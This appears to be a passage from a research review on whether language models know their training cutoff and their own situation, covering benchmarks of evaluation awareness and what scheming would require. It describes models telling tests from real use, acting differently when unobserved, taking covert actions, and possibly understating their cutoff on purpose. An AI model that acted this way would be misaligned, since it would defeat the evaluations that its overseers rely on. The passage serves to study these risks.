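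Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs where the task with the harder label was quicker, GPT-5 was right only twice. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the study's four models would do so by guessing is about 12%. GPT-4o got about half of these pairs right, so the evidence that models judge duration by apparent difficulty is suggestive at best.

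These failures are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they seem. The duration depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the network, none of which a model can learn from its training or see in its prompt, so even a model with complete knowledge of its own training would have to guess. It could know that language models usually write a page in seconds, but GPT-5 and GPT-4o often gave durations that would suit a human worker. They apparently had the general fact available and did not apply it to themselves. Providing the missing information may not be enough. *AgentTime* (2026) cites an earlier test in which agents kept misjudging whether their information was out of date even when they had timestamps.

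In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities, scoring 18 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 15 functions with 14,381 questions. Three of these functions are closely related to this section's subject. For stage judgement, the model has to identify whether a text comes from testing, training or ordinary use. For knowledge boundary, the researchers asked the model whether it knew how to solve a problem, then compared its reply with its actual answer. For self-recognition, the model has to pick which of two texts it probably wrote.

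Scores on the functions did not all improve together. The median model beat the average of all three groups of human volunteers only on stage judgement. In self-awareness, which includes knowledge boundary and self-recognition, even the weakest human group was far ahead of the median model. Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse at listing the conditions they had used to solve a problem and at giving stable answers to questions about themselves, such as their favourite ice cream. DeepSeek-R1 scored well above a Qwen3 model that had almost the same rating for general chat.

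Some of these comparisons are loose. People have little practice at recognising the texts that developers use to test models, so it is not hard to outscore them. The human score for self-recognition appears to be fixed at 100% based on a pilot. The knowledge-boundary score measures how often a model is right about whether it can answer a question, so a model that answers only 10% of questions correctly would score 90% by always saying it doesn't know. None of the 15 functions measures knowledge of the cutoff. A direct test of whether the abilities occur together would ask the same models for their cutoffs, with no date in the prompt, and check whether those that answer accurately also judge stages better than other models of similar general ability.

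### What scheming needs besides a date

A scheming model would need goals that extend beyond the current conversation. It would also have to distinguish training and testing from real use, and behave differently in real use. Knowing its cutoff helps only with making that distinction, and only a little, because safety tests and late stages of training can also contain dates after the cutoff.

Models can distinguish tests from use without relying on dates. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real users' prompts inside Olmo 3 before fine-tuning, and more accurately after it. Base models from the previous generation, OLMo2, could not name a consistent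 current year, so models that lack a usable date may still have some information about whether they are being tested or used. However, the probes may only be detecting that exam questions look different from ordinary chat, which is information about the text rather than the model's own position.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a model that says "yes" when asked whether it is being tested may not have noticed during the original task. There is some evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested affects its actions. The same paper cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions.

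A hypothetical calculation shows how little evidence knowing its cutoff gives that a model knows about its training. Suppose one model in five could recognise its stage of training and act on that knowledge.

| | Right answer if the model has this ability | Right answer if it lacks it | Chance of the ability after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers usually supply the cutoff | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
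| Nobody has supplied it | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

A correct cutoff date is much stronger evidence that a model knows about its own training if the model had to work out the date itself, but even then considerable doubt remains. A wrong date makes this knowledge less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model may be repeating an old stock phrase, as GPT-OSS-120B seemed to do, and a model that was already scheming could understate its cutoff on purpose.

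People who are worried can point out that models have already shown most of the parts separately. Models have acted on facts from training without a reminder, described behaviour that nobody had described to them, and recognised tests. Most of the negative results come from models older than the best ones of late 2026, or from tests in which models weren't allowed to reason in writing. Binder and colleagues warn that a model with detailed knowledge of what it does and doesn't know might infer how its developer evaluates it, even if the developer kept that information out of the training data.

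Sceptics can reply that each part appeared in a narrow test, often after special training, and that success in one has rarely carried over to another. The models' statements about themselves are mostly generic, as are many of the cutoffs they give. Present evidence favours the sceptics on whether models have special knowledge of themselves, but this is only partly reassuring, because a scheming model might not need such knowledge. Developers train and test their models in broadly similar ways, so it could learn most of what it needed from a good general account of how AI models are developed. It would still have to recognise that the account applied to itself, at a particular stage of development. The experiments with invented chatbots skipped this step by naming the chatbot.

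A variation on those experiments could test this. A researcher could write descriptions of five invented models, each with a different cutoff and a different habit, such as replying in German, and fine-tune a real model on all five. Only one cutoff would match the real model's data, and the model would have no other clue to which description was its own. If it adopted the matching habit more often than the other four, and did so again when the researcher repeated the experiment with the habits reassigned, it would have used its own cutoff to infer something else about itself.
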